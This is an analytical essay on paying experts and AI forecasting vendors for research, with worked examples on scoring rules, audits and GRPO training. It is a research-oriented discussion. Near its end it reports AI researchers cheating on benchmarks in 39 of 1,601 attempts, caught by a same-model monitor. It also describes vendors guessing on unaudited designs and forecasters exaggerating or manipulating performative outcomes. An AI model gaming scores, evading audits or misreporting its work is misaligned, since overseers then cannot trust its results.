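The probability that the panel gives a middling product any particular rating is exactly the average of the probabilities for a good product and a bad one. So however the pay for a given report depends on the rating, the expert expects the same amount from a middling product as from one that is equally likely to be good or bad. The company therefore can't reward him for finding out which of these two cases he faces, even though each kind of product has its own most likely rating.

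The problem disappears if no row of the table is a weighted combination of the others, even with negative weights allowed. Xia proves that the principal can then buy any feasible research, however noisy the sign. The condition means that if she saw ratings for a vast number of products, she could work out what proportion were good, middling and bad. A panel satisfies it if it gives each kind of product the correct rating more often than any other rating and spreads its mistakes evenly over the incorrect ratings.

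For signs that fail this condition, Xia gives an exact test. Let P be the table of probabilities, and let c(x) be the cost of reaching posterior x, so that the slope ∇c(x) lists how that cost changes as the probability of each state changes. If every posterior leaves every state possible, the principal can buy the research exactly when, for any two posteriors x and y that it can produce,

∇c(x) − ∇c(y) is a weighted sum of the columns of P.

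The weighted sums of the columns are all the state-by-state patterns of expected pay that a payment rule based on the sign can create. The left-hand side is the pattern needed to stop the expert from learning a little more in one direction and a little less in another.

A principal who can choose which sign to pay on will want to know which is cheaper. Suppose the first panel praises 70 per cent of good products and 30 per cent of bad ones, while a second, stricter panel praises 50 per cent and 20 per cent. The strict panel's praise is slightly stronger evidence that a product is good, but its criticism is weaker evidence that a product is bad, so neither panel is more informative by the usual standard. Xia shows that paying on the first panel is still cheaper, whatever the expert's costs and whatever the principal wants him to learn. In the launch example, using the strict panel would raise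 the expert's average pay from 7 to about 8.07.

### When the decision itself supplies the sign

Often the only evidence of the truth is how well the decision turned out. Shao and Fang (2025), in *Incentivizing Truth Exploration and Honest Reporting*, study a principal who sees a noisy measure of the payoff from acting on the expert's report. The expert either learns the truth at a known cost or learns nothing.

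Shao and Fang's contract pays the expert a fixed prize if the payoff is close to the average expected from a true report. A narrower margin separates true reports from false ones better, but the expert wins less often, so the prize has to be larger. Shao and Fang prove that, under some conditions on the noise, raising the cap on the prize brings the principal's profit closer and closer to the highest possible under any contract that induces honest research. The shortfall shrinks at least as fast as 1 divided by the cap.

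The launch example shows the trade-off. Suppose the company sees only its earnings, which differ from their expected value by 50 on average. The noise follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails. Expected earnings from holding back are the same in both states, so the company pays a flat fee for that recommendation. After a launch, it pays a prize if earnings fall within a margin of 100.

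| Margin around 100 | Prize after a launch | Fee for holding back | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.9 | 6.7 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 51.9 | 5.4 | 7.4 |
| Close to 0 | Very large | 5.3 | 7.3 |

Without noise, the company would pay 6. (Shao and Fang's bound does not cover this example, because it requires the payoff from each report to depend on the truth.)

Shao and Fang show that a principal who eventually observes the truth can always maximise her profit with a contract that pays only for correct reports and encourages honesty, as long as a true report is at least as useful to her as a false one. With noisy feedback, this is no longer guaranteed. In their counterexample, there are four equally likely states, and reporting the first earns the principal 1 whatever the truth is. She therefore cannot tell from her earnings whether that report was correct, so an expert who has done no research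 can make it and collect whatever she pays for it.

The principal would like to pay less for that report, but if she does, an expert who finds that the first state is true will report the second one instead. The expert loses no pay by lying, because both reports earn her 1 in the first state. A contract that induces honest research costs at least 1.667 on average, while one that tolerates the lie costs 1.587, so the principal tolerates it.

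Shao and Fang prove that the principal is better off ensuring honest reports when every false report would cause her a loss that is large compared with both the cost of research and the spread of the noise. Anything she could save by tolerating a lie is then less than the loss from it. Their principal knows the prior, the cost of research and its chance of success, so this result isn't robust to unknown methods either.

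### Searching for a discovery

Some research produces something valuable, such as a drug candidate or an invention. The principal can then pay the expert based on the value of what he brings her, without checking whether his beliefs were right. *Robust Contracting for Sequential Search* (Durandard, Vaidya and Xu, 2025) studies this case for a principal who knows only one of the expert's projects. The expert may have any number of others, so the result is robust in Carroll's sense.

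Each project has a cost and a range of possible results. The expert pursues projects one at a time and can stop whenever he likes. The principal cannot observe this work. The expert then presents one result, possibly an earlier one. His pay depends only on that result's value and cannot be negative.

With the figures from the earlier example of ordinary effort, the known project costs 10 and produces 180 half the time and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 90 − 10 = 80 after costs. No contract can guarantee the principal more than 80, because this project may be the only one the expert has.

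A debt contract gives the principal the full 80. She keeps everything up to a set level, here 160, and the expert keeps anything above it. If the known project succeeds, she receives 160 and he receives 20. It succeeds half the time, so she averages 80 and he averages 10, which just covers his cost.

Suppose the expert also has a free project that is certain to produce a modest result. The table gives the principal's average profit under the debt contract and under two shares of output. One-ninth is the smallest share that covers the cost of the known project, and two-ninths is the share with the highest guarantee.

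| The expert's other project | Share of 1/9 | Share of 2/9 | Debt of 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 70 | 80 |
| Produces 1 for certain | 0.9 | 70.4 | 80.5 |
| Produces 60 for certain | 53.3 | 93.3 | 110 |
| Produces 100 for certain | 88.9 | 77.8 | 130 |

Under the smaller share, even a result of 1 stops the search. The expert would only break even on the known project if he had nothing in hand, so once he has a result that continuing would replace, going on is no longer worth 10. The larger share keeps him searching unless he already has a result above 90, but the principal gives up two-ninths of everything. Under the debt contract, he earns nothing from a result of 100 and will settle only for one above 160, of which the principal receives 160.

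### Why debt replaces a share

When the worker chose a single action, paying the worker a share of output protected the principal against a gamble with lower average output. In a search, a failed gamble does less harm because the expert can still present an earlier result or try something else.

What makes a project worth pursuing is therefore how far its result might exceed what the expert already has. The economist Martin Weitzman summarised this in 1979 with an index r for each project, defined by

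cost of the project = average of the excess of its result over r, counting any shortfall as zero.

For the known project, 10 = 0.5 × (180 − r), so its index r is 160. Someone searching on his own account would pursue this project only if his best result so far were below 160. A debt contract also pays the excess over a threshold. It lowers every project's index by the same amount, so the expert tries projects in the order that is best for both parties together. But it may discourage him from trying projects with a lower index than the known one.

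Other contracts guarantee the same 80. Durandard and colleagues show that a contract is optimal if and only if it never pays more than the excess over 80 and pays 10 on average on the known project. One such contract gives the expert a fifth of the excess, and another gives him the whole excess, capped at 20.

Further assumptions favour one form over the others. If the expert can repeat projects, as when an oil company drills again in the same field, only the debt of 160 is optimal, and the guarantee rises to 160 because he keeps trying until he succeeds. If he is risk-averse, a capped payment is best. If the principal can hide or neglect part of the proceeds, as a publisher might, she needs to keep a share of the upside. The resulting contract resembles an author's, in which royalties begin only after the book has earned back the advance.

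The debt contract leaves no margin for error about the known project. If the project actually costs 12, the expert would lose 2 on average by pursuing it, so he doesn't start. A principal who knows only that the cost is at most 12 should set the debt at 156, which guarantees her 78. Even when she has the cost right, the debt of 160 leaves the expert indifferent between pursuing the project and doing nothing, so she may want to set it slightly lower.

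Durandard and colleagues find that when the principal knows more projects, she can no longer be sure of capturing the full surplus. The best contract still withholds pay for low results, but its shape for higher results depends on the projects she knows.

### Paying for proof

A principal who would never otherwise learn the state can still pay for conclusive evidence of it. The motivating example in *Brave New Data* (Zou, 2026) is a firm that hires software developers to check whether a task belongs in a test of AI systems' coding ability. A developer starts with a private opinion about the task and can then look for conclusive evidence, which Zou calls a certificate. The developer can hide a certificate but can't forge one.

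In the launch example, the expert begins with a private probability that the product is good, which the company considers equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. He reports this probability, then chooses whether to look for proof that the product is good or proof that it is bad. His effort q is the probability that he finds the proof if it exists. In Zou's units, this effort costs him kq²/2, and either kind of wrong decision costs the company 1. The company knows k and how the search works, so this contract is not robust in Carroll's sense.

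The company and the expert want to search in different directions. Suppose the expert thinks the product is good with probability 0.7 and would search with an effort of 0.5. The company would launch on his opinion alone and be wrong 30 per cent of the time. If he looks for proof that the product is bad, he finds it 15 per cent of the time, and each find prevents a mistaken launch. Looking for proof that the product is good is worthless to the company because it would launch whatever he found. Even if he found nothing, the probability that the product is good would fall only to 0.54. Yet if both proofs earned the same reward, the expert would choose this second search, because it succeeds 35 per cent of the time.

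The company can't simply reward each expert for proof against his own opinion, because an expert who thought the product was probably good would claim to think the opposite and collect the reward for confirming what he believed. Zou shows that the company loses nothing by ignoring the initial opinion when it sets the payments. It pays nothing if the expert finds no proof, and it offers either the same reward for both kinds of proof or a reward for only one.

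Equal rewards are best when search is easy (k below about 0.10). Experts then look for what they expect to find, but they search so thoroughly that failing to find it is strong evidence against it. The direction of the search hardly matters, because a full-effort search in either direction reveals the state.

When search costs more, the company does better to reward only one kind of proof, even if the two mistakes are equally costly and the product is equally likely to be good or bad at the outset. If the company rewards only proof that the product is good, experts who think it is bad can no longer earn an easy reward for confirming their view, so they look for evidence that they are wrong. They seldom find any, but whenever they do, it changes the decision. Experts who think the product is good keep looking for proof that it is.

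At the point where the company switches, the reward rises from about 0.161 to 0.185, but the chance of paying it falls from 0.734 to 0.449, so average pay falls from about 0.118 to 0.083. This saving offsets the loss from less accurate decisions. The company could equally well reward only proof that the product is bad.

### What silence means

An expert loses nothing by disclosing a certificate, so if he presents none, the company can infer that he didn't find one. How much this tells the company depends on how hard he searched, and therefore on the reward. Take an expert who starts at 0.6 when the company rewards only proof that the product is good:

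| Search cost k | Best reward | His effort | Probability of a good product if he finds nothing | Decision if he finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.284 | 0.85 | 0.18 | Hold back |
| 0.4 | 0.072 | 0.11 | 0.57 | Launch |

At the lower cost, the company reverses its decision if he stays silent. At the higher cost, it launches whether or not he finds proof, so it gains nothing from any reward it pays him. It can't avoid such payments, because the same reward encourages useful searches by experts who start with lower probabilities.

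The best reward drops abruptly when k passes about 0.28. Below that point, the company holds the product back if the expert stays silent, regardless of the expert's initial opinion. Above it, the company goes ahead despite silence if the initial opinion strongly favoured the product. The company then cuts the reward because more of it would go to experts whose searches don't affect the decision.

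The company still needs the expert's initial opinion to interpret the silence. The payments don't depend on that opinion, so the expert neither gains nor loses by stating it honestly, and the result relies on the convention that an indifferent expert tells the truth.

### Findings that come from trying again

Zou's certificates are never wrong, but most evidence is fallible. An expert rewarded for a particular finding can engage in data dredging, running analyses until he gets that finding and reporting only the ones that suit him.

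Suppose the company can't observe the product's quality and pays the expert for a favourable result from the customer survey. The survey is right 80 per cent of the time, and the expert can repeat it at almost no cost. After nine surveys, almost every good product has at least one favourable result, but so do 87 per cent of bad products. A favourable report then raises the probability that the product is good to only 0.54, compared with 0.8 if the expert had run the survey once.

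Paying more for stronger findings can make the strongest reports the least believable. Suppose the favourable results are either strong or mild:

| Product | Strong result | Mild result | Unfavourable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| Bad | 1% | 19% | 80% |

If an expert runs one survey and reports the result, the product is good with probability 0.91 after a strong result and 0.79 after a mild one. Now suppose half of all experts repeat the survey until they get a strong result. These experts report a strong result for every product, so the probability that a product is good after a strong report drops to 0.52. The probability after a mild report is still 0.79, because only an expert who stopped after one survey would report a mild result.

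A company that understands this should give the extreme report almost no weight. Launching after such a report is worth 52, only 2 more than holding back, so any reward above 2 for the report loses money. The company can calculate this only if it knows how often each result occurs and how many experts repeat their surveys, so the calculation doesn't protect it against unknown methods.

Repeated surveys help the company if it can base the expert's pay on the truth. An expert who earns a bonus for a right answer could run nine independent surveys and report the majority result, which would be right 98 per cent of the time. Repeated surveys also help if pay depends on a sign of the truth that the expert can't influence, such as the panel's verdict.

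### Keeping out people who know nothing

All these contracts may also attract people who can't do the research, because an impostor whose pay can't fall below zero loses nothing by guessing.

Fines can keep out someone who would only guess. Suppose the company can verify whether the product is good or bad, and pays 3 for a right answer but charges 27 for a wrong one. An expert who runs the known experiment is always right and nets 1 after his costs. Someone who thinks the two states are equally likely expects to lose 12 by guessing.

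The threat works because the real expert can learn before he answers. If he had only an opinion, say that the product was good with probability 0.7, an impostor who held the same opinion for no good reason would expect the same pay from every report, so any contract that attracted the expert would also attract the impostor. Whitmeyer and Zhang study this problem in *Redeeming Falsifiability?* (2026). According to Zou, they find conditions under which experts' ability to learn allows contracts based on outcomes to distinguish them from non-experts, even when initial beliefs are private.

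The company can set the fine of 27 without knowing what methods people might use. To expect to break even, a person must think he will be right at least 90 per cent of the time, however he reaches his answer. The company does need to know that a real expert can meet this standard at a cost of no more than 3, or the fine will deter him too. The contract also can't exclude an impostor who is wrongly convinced that he knows the answer.

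Without fines, good alternatives elsewhere can still deter some people who would only guess. If everyone could earn 5 elsewhere and the company offers a bonus of 8, the expert nets 6 by doing the research and accepts, while someone with no opinion expects 4 from guessing and stays away. But anyone more than 62.5 per cent sure of the answer will also accept, and may do no research.

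## AI forecasters paid or trained by score, 2025 and 2026

Forecasting is the AI task closest to the theory, because the forecaster reports a probability and the outcome usually becomes known. A buyer can use a scoring rule to set a vendor's pay, and a developer can use the same rule as the reward when training a language model to forecast.

A vendor fits the theory well because it wants money, can afford only limited fines, and must pay for the computing its research uses. In training, the reward is only a number that the software uses to adjust the model. Under a common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model answers the same question several times, and the software then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely.

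| Assumption in the theory | Vendor paid by score | Model rewarded in training |
|---|---|---|
| The expert wants money | Yes | No |
| Pay cannot fall below zero | Roughly, if the vendor has little to lose | No, negative rewards cost nobody anything |
| Research costs the expert something | Yes | Only if the developer deducts a charge for it |
| The expert does whatever pays best | Plausible | Only as far as the training succeeds |

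The launch company had to scale up the quadratic rule to cover the cost of the expert's research. A model in training doesn't need to be compensated, so any gain in its score favours doing the research. The state-dependent term also has no effect, because all the answers in a group concern the same question and outcome. An amount added for that outcome raises each answer's score and the group's average equally, so it cancels out.

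After training, the model receives no reward when it forecasts for clients, and the vendor decides how much searching to pay for. A buyer therefore still has to consider the vendor's incentives.

### Rewarding an honest report

Developers often reward a model only for correct answers, which encourages confident guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence q as well, and used the reward

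c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer is right with probability p and the model reports q = p, the average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly.

The logarithmic score doesn't work in this formula because a model can score higher by giving a wrong answer on purpose. An answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right would earn 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, while an answer certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, would earn 0.

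Damani and colleagues trained a small open model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They supplied eight paragraphs with each question and left out one or both of the relevant ones in two-thirds of cases. To measure calibration, they grouped answers by stated confidence and compared the average confidence in each group with the share that was right. The average gap was 0.37 for a model rewarded only for correct answers and 0.03 for one trained with the combined reward. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 63.0 and 62.1 per cent respectively. On six other sets of questions, the average gap was 0.46 for the first model and 0.21 for the second.

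Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, applied a similar idea to real events. They trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and 100,000 synthetic ones, and supplied news headlines from before each forecast date. The reward was minus the Brier score, the squared error of the forecast. On 1,265 later questions, where always answering 50 per cent would score 0.25 and lower is better, the results were:

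| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The headlines were fixed in advance, so the reward could improve only how evidence was used, not how it was found. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes an experiment with the same limit by the forecasting start-up Mantic. Mantic's research agents gathered material on about 10,000 questions, and a separate model then learned to turn it into probabilities. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always answering 50 per cent scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. A version trained without the research or Mantic's forecasting tools gained only 3 points.

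These experiments also show how far training is from the theory's assumption that the expert maximizes its expected payment. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained copies of one model with five strictly proper rules, using the same 7,076 questions and news summaries. Such an expert would give the same forecasts under all five rules. The trained copies had similar Brier scores, from 0.165 to 0.173 (0.186 before training), but their calibration errors ranged from 0.043 with the logarithmic rule to 0.095 with a rule that puts most of its weight on forecasts near 0.5. Most of the rules had only one training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

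### Rewarding the search for evidence

Two experiments from 2026 let the model find its own evidence during training. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, trained a model on 1,028 Polymarket events. It made forecasts on several dates before each event resolved, and could search a news archive that contained only articles available by then. Training reduced its Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 on 230 later events. (This version of the score adds up the squared errors over all the possible outcomes, so it can be as high as 2.)

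Ye and colleagues prove that a forecaster's expected shortfall under a strictly proper scoring rule is the sum of two losses, one from failing to find available evidence and one from reporting the wrong probability given the evidence it has. To separate the two losses, they saved the articles the model found before training and those it found after, then had both versions of the model forecast from each set without searching further.

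| Version making the forecast | No articles | Articles found before training | Articles found after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| Trained | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |

Training lowered the score from 0.702 to 0.628, an improvement of 0.074. Better articles account for 0.014 to 0.016 of this, about a fifth, and better use of the articles accounts for the rest. Two models from other companies also forecast slightly better with the articles found after training, so the benefit of better searching was not limited to the model that did the searching.

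The reward therefore improved evidence gathering only slightly. The untrained model already gained 0.099 from its own searches, and training added 0.016. The improvement may be small because a single outcome determines the reward for every search and reasoning step behind a forecast, so the reward is a weak signal about any one search.

Training on fixed evidence may discourage searching. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecaster trained on supplied news excerpts. Ye and colleagues trained their own model with this method and gave it search tools. The trained model used the tools 8.3 times per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model. Its forecasts were worse than the untrained model's on one of the two tests and better on the other.

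The results in *Do Your Own Research* (2026) are harder to interpret. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues trained a small model on 2,113 Polymarket questions and let it search the web, with filters to remove anything published after the forecast date. Its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and its searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question. They take the drop in searches as a sign of discipline, because the model repeated fewer searches that had returned nothing useful. But they did not test whether it found better evidence, and calibration improved by a similar proportion in a version trained with search switched off.

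They also report that the trained model scored 0.254 on 265 questions, beating the much larger Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0.256. Always answering 50 per cent would have scored 0.25 and beaten both. A forecast cost about $0.011 with the trained model and $0.24 with Opus. A vendor paid by score would therefore have had an incentive to use the trained model, or to skip the research and answer 50 per cent.

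### How good AI forecasters are now

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Hundreds of people and AI systems had entered, and AI systems also came second and fifth. In February, the organiser, Metaculus (2026), had said that professional forecasters were still ahead and had projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027.

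The other main comparison is ForecastBench, a continually updated test on events that have not yet happened. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, announced in July that the best systems had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, so the AI systems are competing with a fixed target. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions. But Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose writer works with an AI forecasting company, also regards the recent tournament successes as more like exhibition results than strict head-to-head contests.

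For a buyer, the more important comparison may be with a market price that anyone can look up. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) examines the ForecastBench questions on which forecasters were shown a prediction market's price. As of 11 August, 442 of the 527 forecasters tested had scored worse than the price they were given, and none, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten it.

Copying the price is therefore a free shortcut of the kind that determines Carroll's worst case. Suppose the price of a contract implies a probability of 0.6. Under the quadratic rule, a vendor who copies it expects a score of 0.76. A vendor whose research is equally likely to move its belief to 0.4 or 0.8 expects 0.80. The buyer would like to pay only for the difference by subtracting the price's score, which is 0.84 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Copying would then earn nothing, and research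 would earn 0.04 on average.

Limited liability rules out this subtraction, since a vendor who reported 0.8 would owe 0.28 if the event didn't happen. The buyer could make it only if the vendor put down a deposit.

Many questions that companies want answered have no market price. The launch company, for instance, wants to know how its product would do if launched. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems were significantly worse at such conditional questions than at ordinary ones. It adds that the institute is still working on an up-to-date measure. Success in tournaments is therefore weak evidence that an AI system would do well on the forecasts a decision-maker would commission.

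### Prizes for coming first

A buyer choosing among several forecasters might offer a prize to whichever scores best. Such a prize makes honest reporting unprofitable, even if the score is strictly proper.

Suppose ten experts have seen the same favourable customer survey, so each believes the product is good with probability 0.8. The expert with the lowest Brier score wins a prize, and tied experts split it. If all ten report 0.8, each expects a tenth of the prize. An expert who reports 1 instead wins the whole prize when the product is good, which is 80 per cent of the time. If everyone reports 1, an expert who switches to 0 wins the whole prize when the product is bad, which is 20 per cent of the time.

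All ten experts believe the probability is 0.8, but in equilibrium eight report 1 and two report 0. Each again expects a tenth of the prize and would expect less after changing their report.

If the company followed one of these reports at random, its decisions would be worth 59 on average, compared with 65 if it had the survey result itself. The prize also gives the experts little reason to run the survey. Suppose eight of them report what the survey suggests and two report the opposite. If one of the eight skipped the survey and always reported 1, that expert's expected share of the prize would fall from 10 per cent to 8.3 per cent. With a hundred experts in the same proportions, it would fall from 1 per cent to 0.98 per cent.

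Carroll's guarantee does not hold under such a prize, because it requires the expert's pay to depend on what his advice earns. When his pay depends on his rivals' reports instead, he can get his minimum acceptable pay by giving worthless advice.

The Metaculus Cup avoids most of this problem by dividing its $5,000 prize among the human entrants in proportion to their points. In a large field, one entrant hardly affects the total, so each entrant's share is almost proportional to their score. But a start-up that enters for publicity may still care more about coming first than about its points.

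Training can introduce the same fault. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the group has only two answers, this acts as a prize for coming first, because the better answer always gets 1 and the other −1, however close their rewards were.

Some of the distortion remains in larger groups. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.8 and the model's reports cluster around 0.8. Under the Brier score, raising a report slightly gains 0.4 per unit if the event happens and loses 1.6 per unit if it doesn't. The gain is four times as likely as the loss, so they cancel on average. But the group's rewards are four times as spread out when the event doesn't happen. Dividing by the spread makes the gain and the loss equal in size, so the more frequent gain outweighs the loss and the reports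 move towards 1.

Turtel and colleagues saw this in their 2025 experiment. Under standard GRPO, 39.3 per cent of forecasts were below 10 per cent or above 90 per cent, many of them exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the figure was 7.9 per cent. Ye and colleagues extended the analysis to questions with more than two outcomes and found that the division made probabilities less accurate but hardly changed how often the outcome the model rated most likely was right.

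### Forecasts that change the outcome

In a 1956 note on scoring rules, McCarthy assumed that neither the forecaster nor the client could influence the event, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out. This assumption can fail when clients act on forecasts. Mantic's co-founder told The Straits Times (*Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*) that AI forecasts were probably already having a small effect on financial markets, because some of the company's customers used them when trading.

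A performative forecast affects the outcome it predicts. Suppose retailers stock more of a product when the published forecast r of its success is higher, so that the product succeeds with probability 0.4 + 0.4r. The only honest forecast is two-thirds, because publishing it makes the probability two-thirds. The quadratic rule pays 0.778 on average for that forecast. Reporting 1 raises the probability of success to 0.8 and the average payment to 0.80, so the forecaster earns more by reporting that success is certain while believing its probability is 0.8.

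Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a forecast a fixed point if it still matches the forecaster's belief after publication. They show that the report with the highest expected score is generally not a fixed point. Some scoring rules bring that report as close to a fixed point as the principal likes when there are only two outcomes and the forecast's influence is bounded, but this is impossible with more than two outcomes.

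One can see how a rule helps in the retail example by changing the expert's pay curve. If V is the curve and the forecast's influence has slope 0.4, the best report r exceeds the resulting belief by

0.4 × V′(r)/V″(r),

unless the best report is at 0 or 1. A curve whose slope is small compared with its curvature therefore keeps the exaggeration small. With V(q) = e^(10q), the ratio is always 0.1, so the forecaster exaggerates by only 0.04, reporting about 0.73 and believing 0.69.

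This curve is a poor way to pay for research because it is almost flat at low beliefs. Its height at 0.5 is less than 1 per cent of its height at 1, so an expert whose research moved his belief only within the range from 0 to 0.5 would gain almost nothing. The rule also doesn't stop him from preferring the outcome that pays more. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that strictly proper rules can reward experts for manipulating events, and constructs a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation.

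Most of the training experiments avoid this problem because they use questions that have already resolved, so a new forecast can't affect the outcome. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains models on questions that are still open. Its reward could favour forecasts that influence the outcome if people saw and acted on those forecasts before the questions resolved.

Carroll's guarantee also fails when forecasts are performative, because it depends on the expert being unable to affect the state. Suppose the launch company offers its bonus of 10 for a right answer, and the expert can publish a forecast that the product will certainly fail, which leads retailers to refuse it and so makes it fail. He collects 10 without doing any research, while the known experiment would leave him with 8. The company holds the product back, earns 50 and keeps 40 after paying him, which is 17 less than it was guaranteed and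 10 less than it would have earned by hiring nobody. The guarantee requires the posteriors to average to the prior of 0.5, but the expert has reduced the probability of a good product to zero.

The state-dependent term contributes to the problem because it leaves incentives unchanged only if the expert can't affect the state. Under a plain share of 0.2, with nothing subtracted, he would earn 20 for correctly recommending a launch and 10 for correctly recommending against one. The known experiment would then leave him with 13 on average, while making the product fail would still earn him 10, so he would do the research. Subtracting 50 from the value of a good product saves the company money, but it also removes the expert's reason to want it to succeed.

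## Commissioning research from AI systems with opaque methods

A company that buys research from an AI vendor usually can't see how the system reached its answer. Carroll's contract doesn't require it to.

### A batch of product designs

Suppose the launch company has 1,000 new product designs, half of them good, and asks an AI vendor which ones work. Each design has the same payoffs as the original product: 100 for launching a good one, 0 for launching a bad one and 50 for holding back. To apply the theory, the company has to specify four things:

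- The state is whether the design passes a laboratory test. The test takes three months, and the company must decide sooner.
- The decision is whether to launch the design, hold it back, or gamble on a large factory as well.
- The known experiment is the vendor's standard pipeline, which searches the literature, runs simulations and gives a verdict. In a supervised trial on old designs, it was right 90 per cent of the time, for good and bad designs alike, and the computing cost 1.8 per design.
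- The paid list contains launching and holding back, but not the gamble.

Decisions based on the pipeline are worth 70 on average. Subtracting 50 for each good design, or 25 on average, leaves 45. By Carroll's formula, the best share is √(1.8/45) = 0.2, which again means a bonus of 10 for a right answer. The guarantee is 25 + 0.8 × (45 − 9) = 53.8 per design, compared with 50 if the company hires nobody.

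The vendor nets 9 − 1.8 = 7.2 per design by running the pipeline. It would use another model, or a chain of agents that nobody can follow, only if that netted at least 7.2, so even a free method would have to be right at least 72 per cent of the time.

The short list matters here because if the company also paid on the gamble, its best guarantee would be (√70 − √1.8)², or about 49.4, and the company would do better to hire nobody.

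The company should also check whether it could run the pipeline itself. If it could do so at a cost of 1.8, it would keep 68.2 per design, far more than the contract guarantees. The contract is useful only if the company lacks the software, data or staff to do the work.

The supervised trial may overstate the pipeline's accuracy. If the test results for the old designs were online, the model may have learned them in training. If the pipeline is right only 80 per cent of the time on new designs, the bonus of 10 guarantees only 49.8. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by testing agents on questions from papers that were not yet public.

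AI research can be very cheap, which raises the guarantee. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) spent about $4 an hour on language-model use for each AI researcher and paid human researchers $150 an hour. If the pipeline's cost fell in the same proportion, from 1.8 to 0.048, the best bonus would be about 1.6 and the guarantee would rise to 67.1. The company would then give up less than 3 of the 70 that the pipeline's advice is worth, without inspecting the method.

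### Checking one finding in ten

These guarantees leave out the cost of establishing the state. If each laboratory test costs 30, testing every design would reduce the guarantee from 53.8 to 23.8.

The company can instead test one design in ten, chosen at random after the vendor has submitted all its verdicts. It pays 100 for each right answer among the designs it tests and nothing for the rest. A right answer is still worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 to the vendor on average, so a risk-neutral vendor behaves as it would if the company tested everything. The tests now cost 3 per design, and the guarantee is 50.8.

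| Designs tested | Bonus for a right answer | Cost of tests per design | Guarantee | Standard deviation of the vendor's total pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 30 | 23.8 | 95 |
| One in 10 | 100 | 3 | 50.8 | 300 |
| One in 100 | 1,000 | 0.3 | 53.5 | 949 |

The vendor's total pay averages 9,000 in every row if it uses the pipeline throughout. Rarer tests save money but make its pay less predictable, which a cautious vendor would want compensation for. The last column also assumes that the vendor's mistakes are independent, but an AI system may make the same mistake about every design with a certain feature, which would make the vendor's pay vary more.

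The vendor also has to trust that the designs to be tested are drawn at random, because the company saves 100 whenever it tests a design the vendor got wrong instead of one it got right. Both sides may therefore want a third party to choose the designs.

### When the vendor can predict the audits

The larger bonus preserves incentives only if every design seems to the vendor equally likely to be tested. Suppose the vendor knows which designs the company will test, perhaps because the laboratory can handle only small products. It runs the pipeline on those and guesses the rest. The company's decisions are then worth 0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 50 = 52 on average. After paying the vendor 9 and the laboratory 3, the company keeps 40 per design, 10 less than if it had hired nobody. The audits don't reveal this, because 90 per cent of the tested verdicts are right, just as in the trial.

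The vendor can gain by guessing even if it doesn't know exactly which designs are in the sample. For any design with less than a 4.5 per cent chance of being tested, it does better to guess than to run the pipeline. If it can tell that half the designs have an 18 per cent chance and the other half a 2 per cent chance, it will guess on the second half. The company then keeps 48.4.

Chen and colleagues guarded against this kind of foresight when they used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 as an automated researcher. Its task was to find training methods that reduced faults such as deception and sycophancy in small language models. The state was the small models' scores on public benchmarks, which a separate program calculated.

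For each fault, the AI researchers knew the names of three to five benchmarks but never saw the test questions, and they did not know that a further, hidden benchmark existed. For all ten faults, the method that scored best on the known benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the hidden one. Improvements did not carry over in this way when the researchers worked with only one benchmark.

The scoring rule also discouraged them from concentrating on the easiest benchmark. The score was the geometric mean of the improvements. A method that closed 90 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none of it on a third therefore scored zero, whereas an ordinary average would have given it 60 per cent.

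A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the AI researcher had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, a mild form of data dredging. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard. This is encouraging, but the monitor was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, and Chen and colleagues say that their AI researchers were not trying hard to avoid detection.

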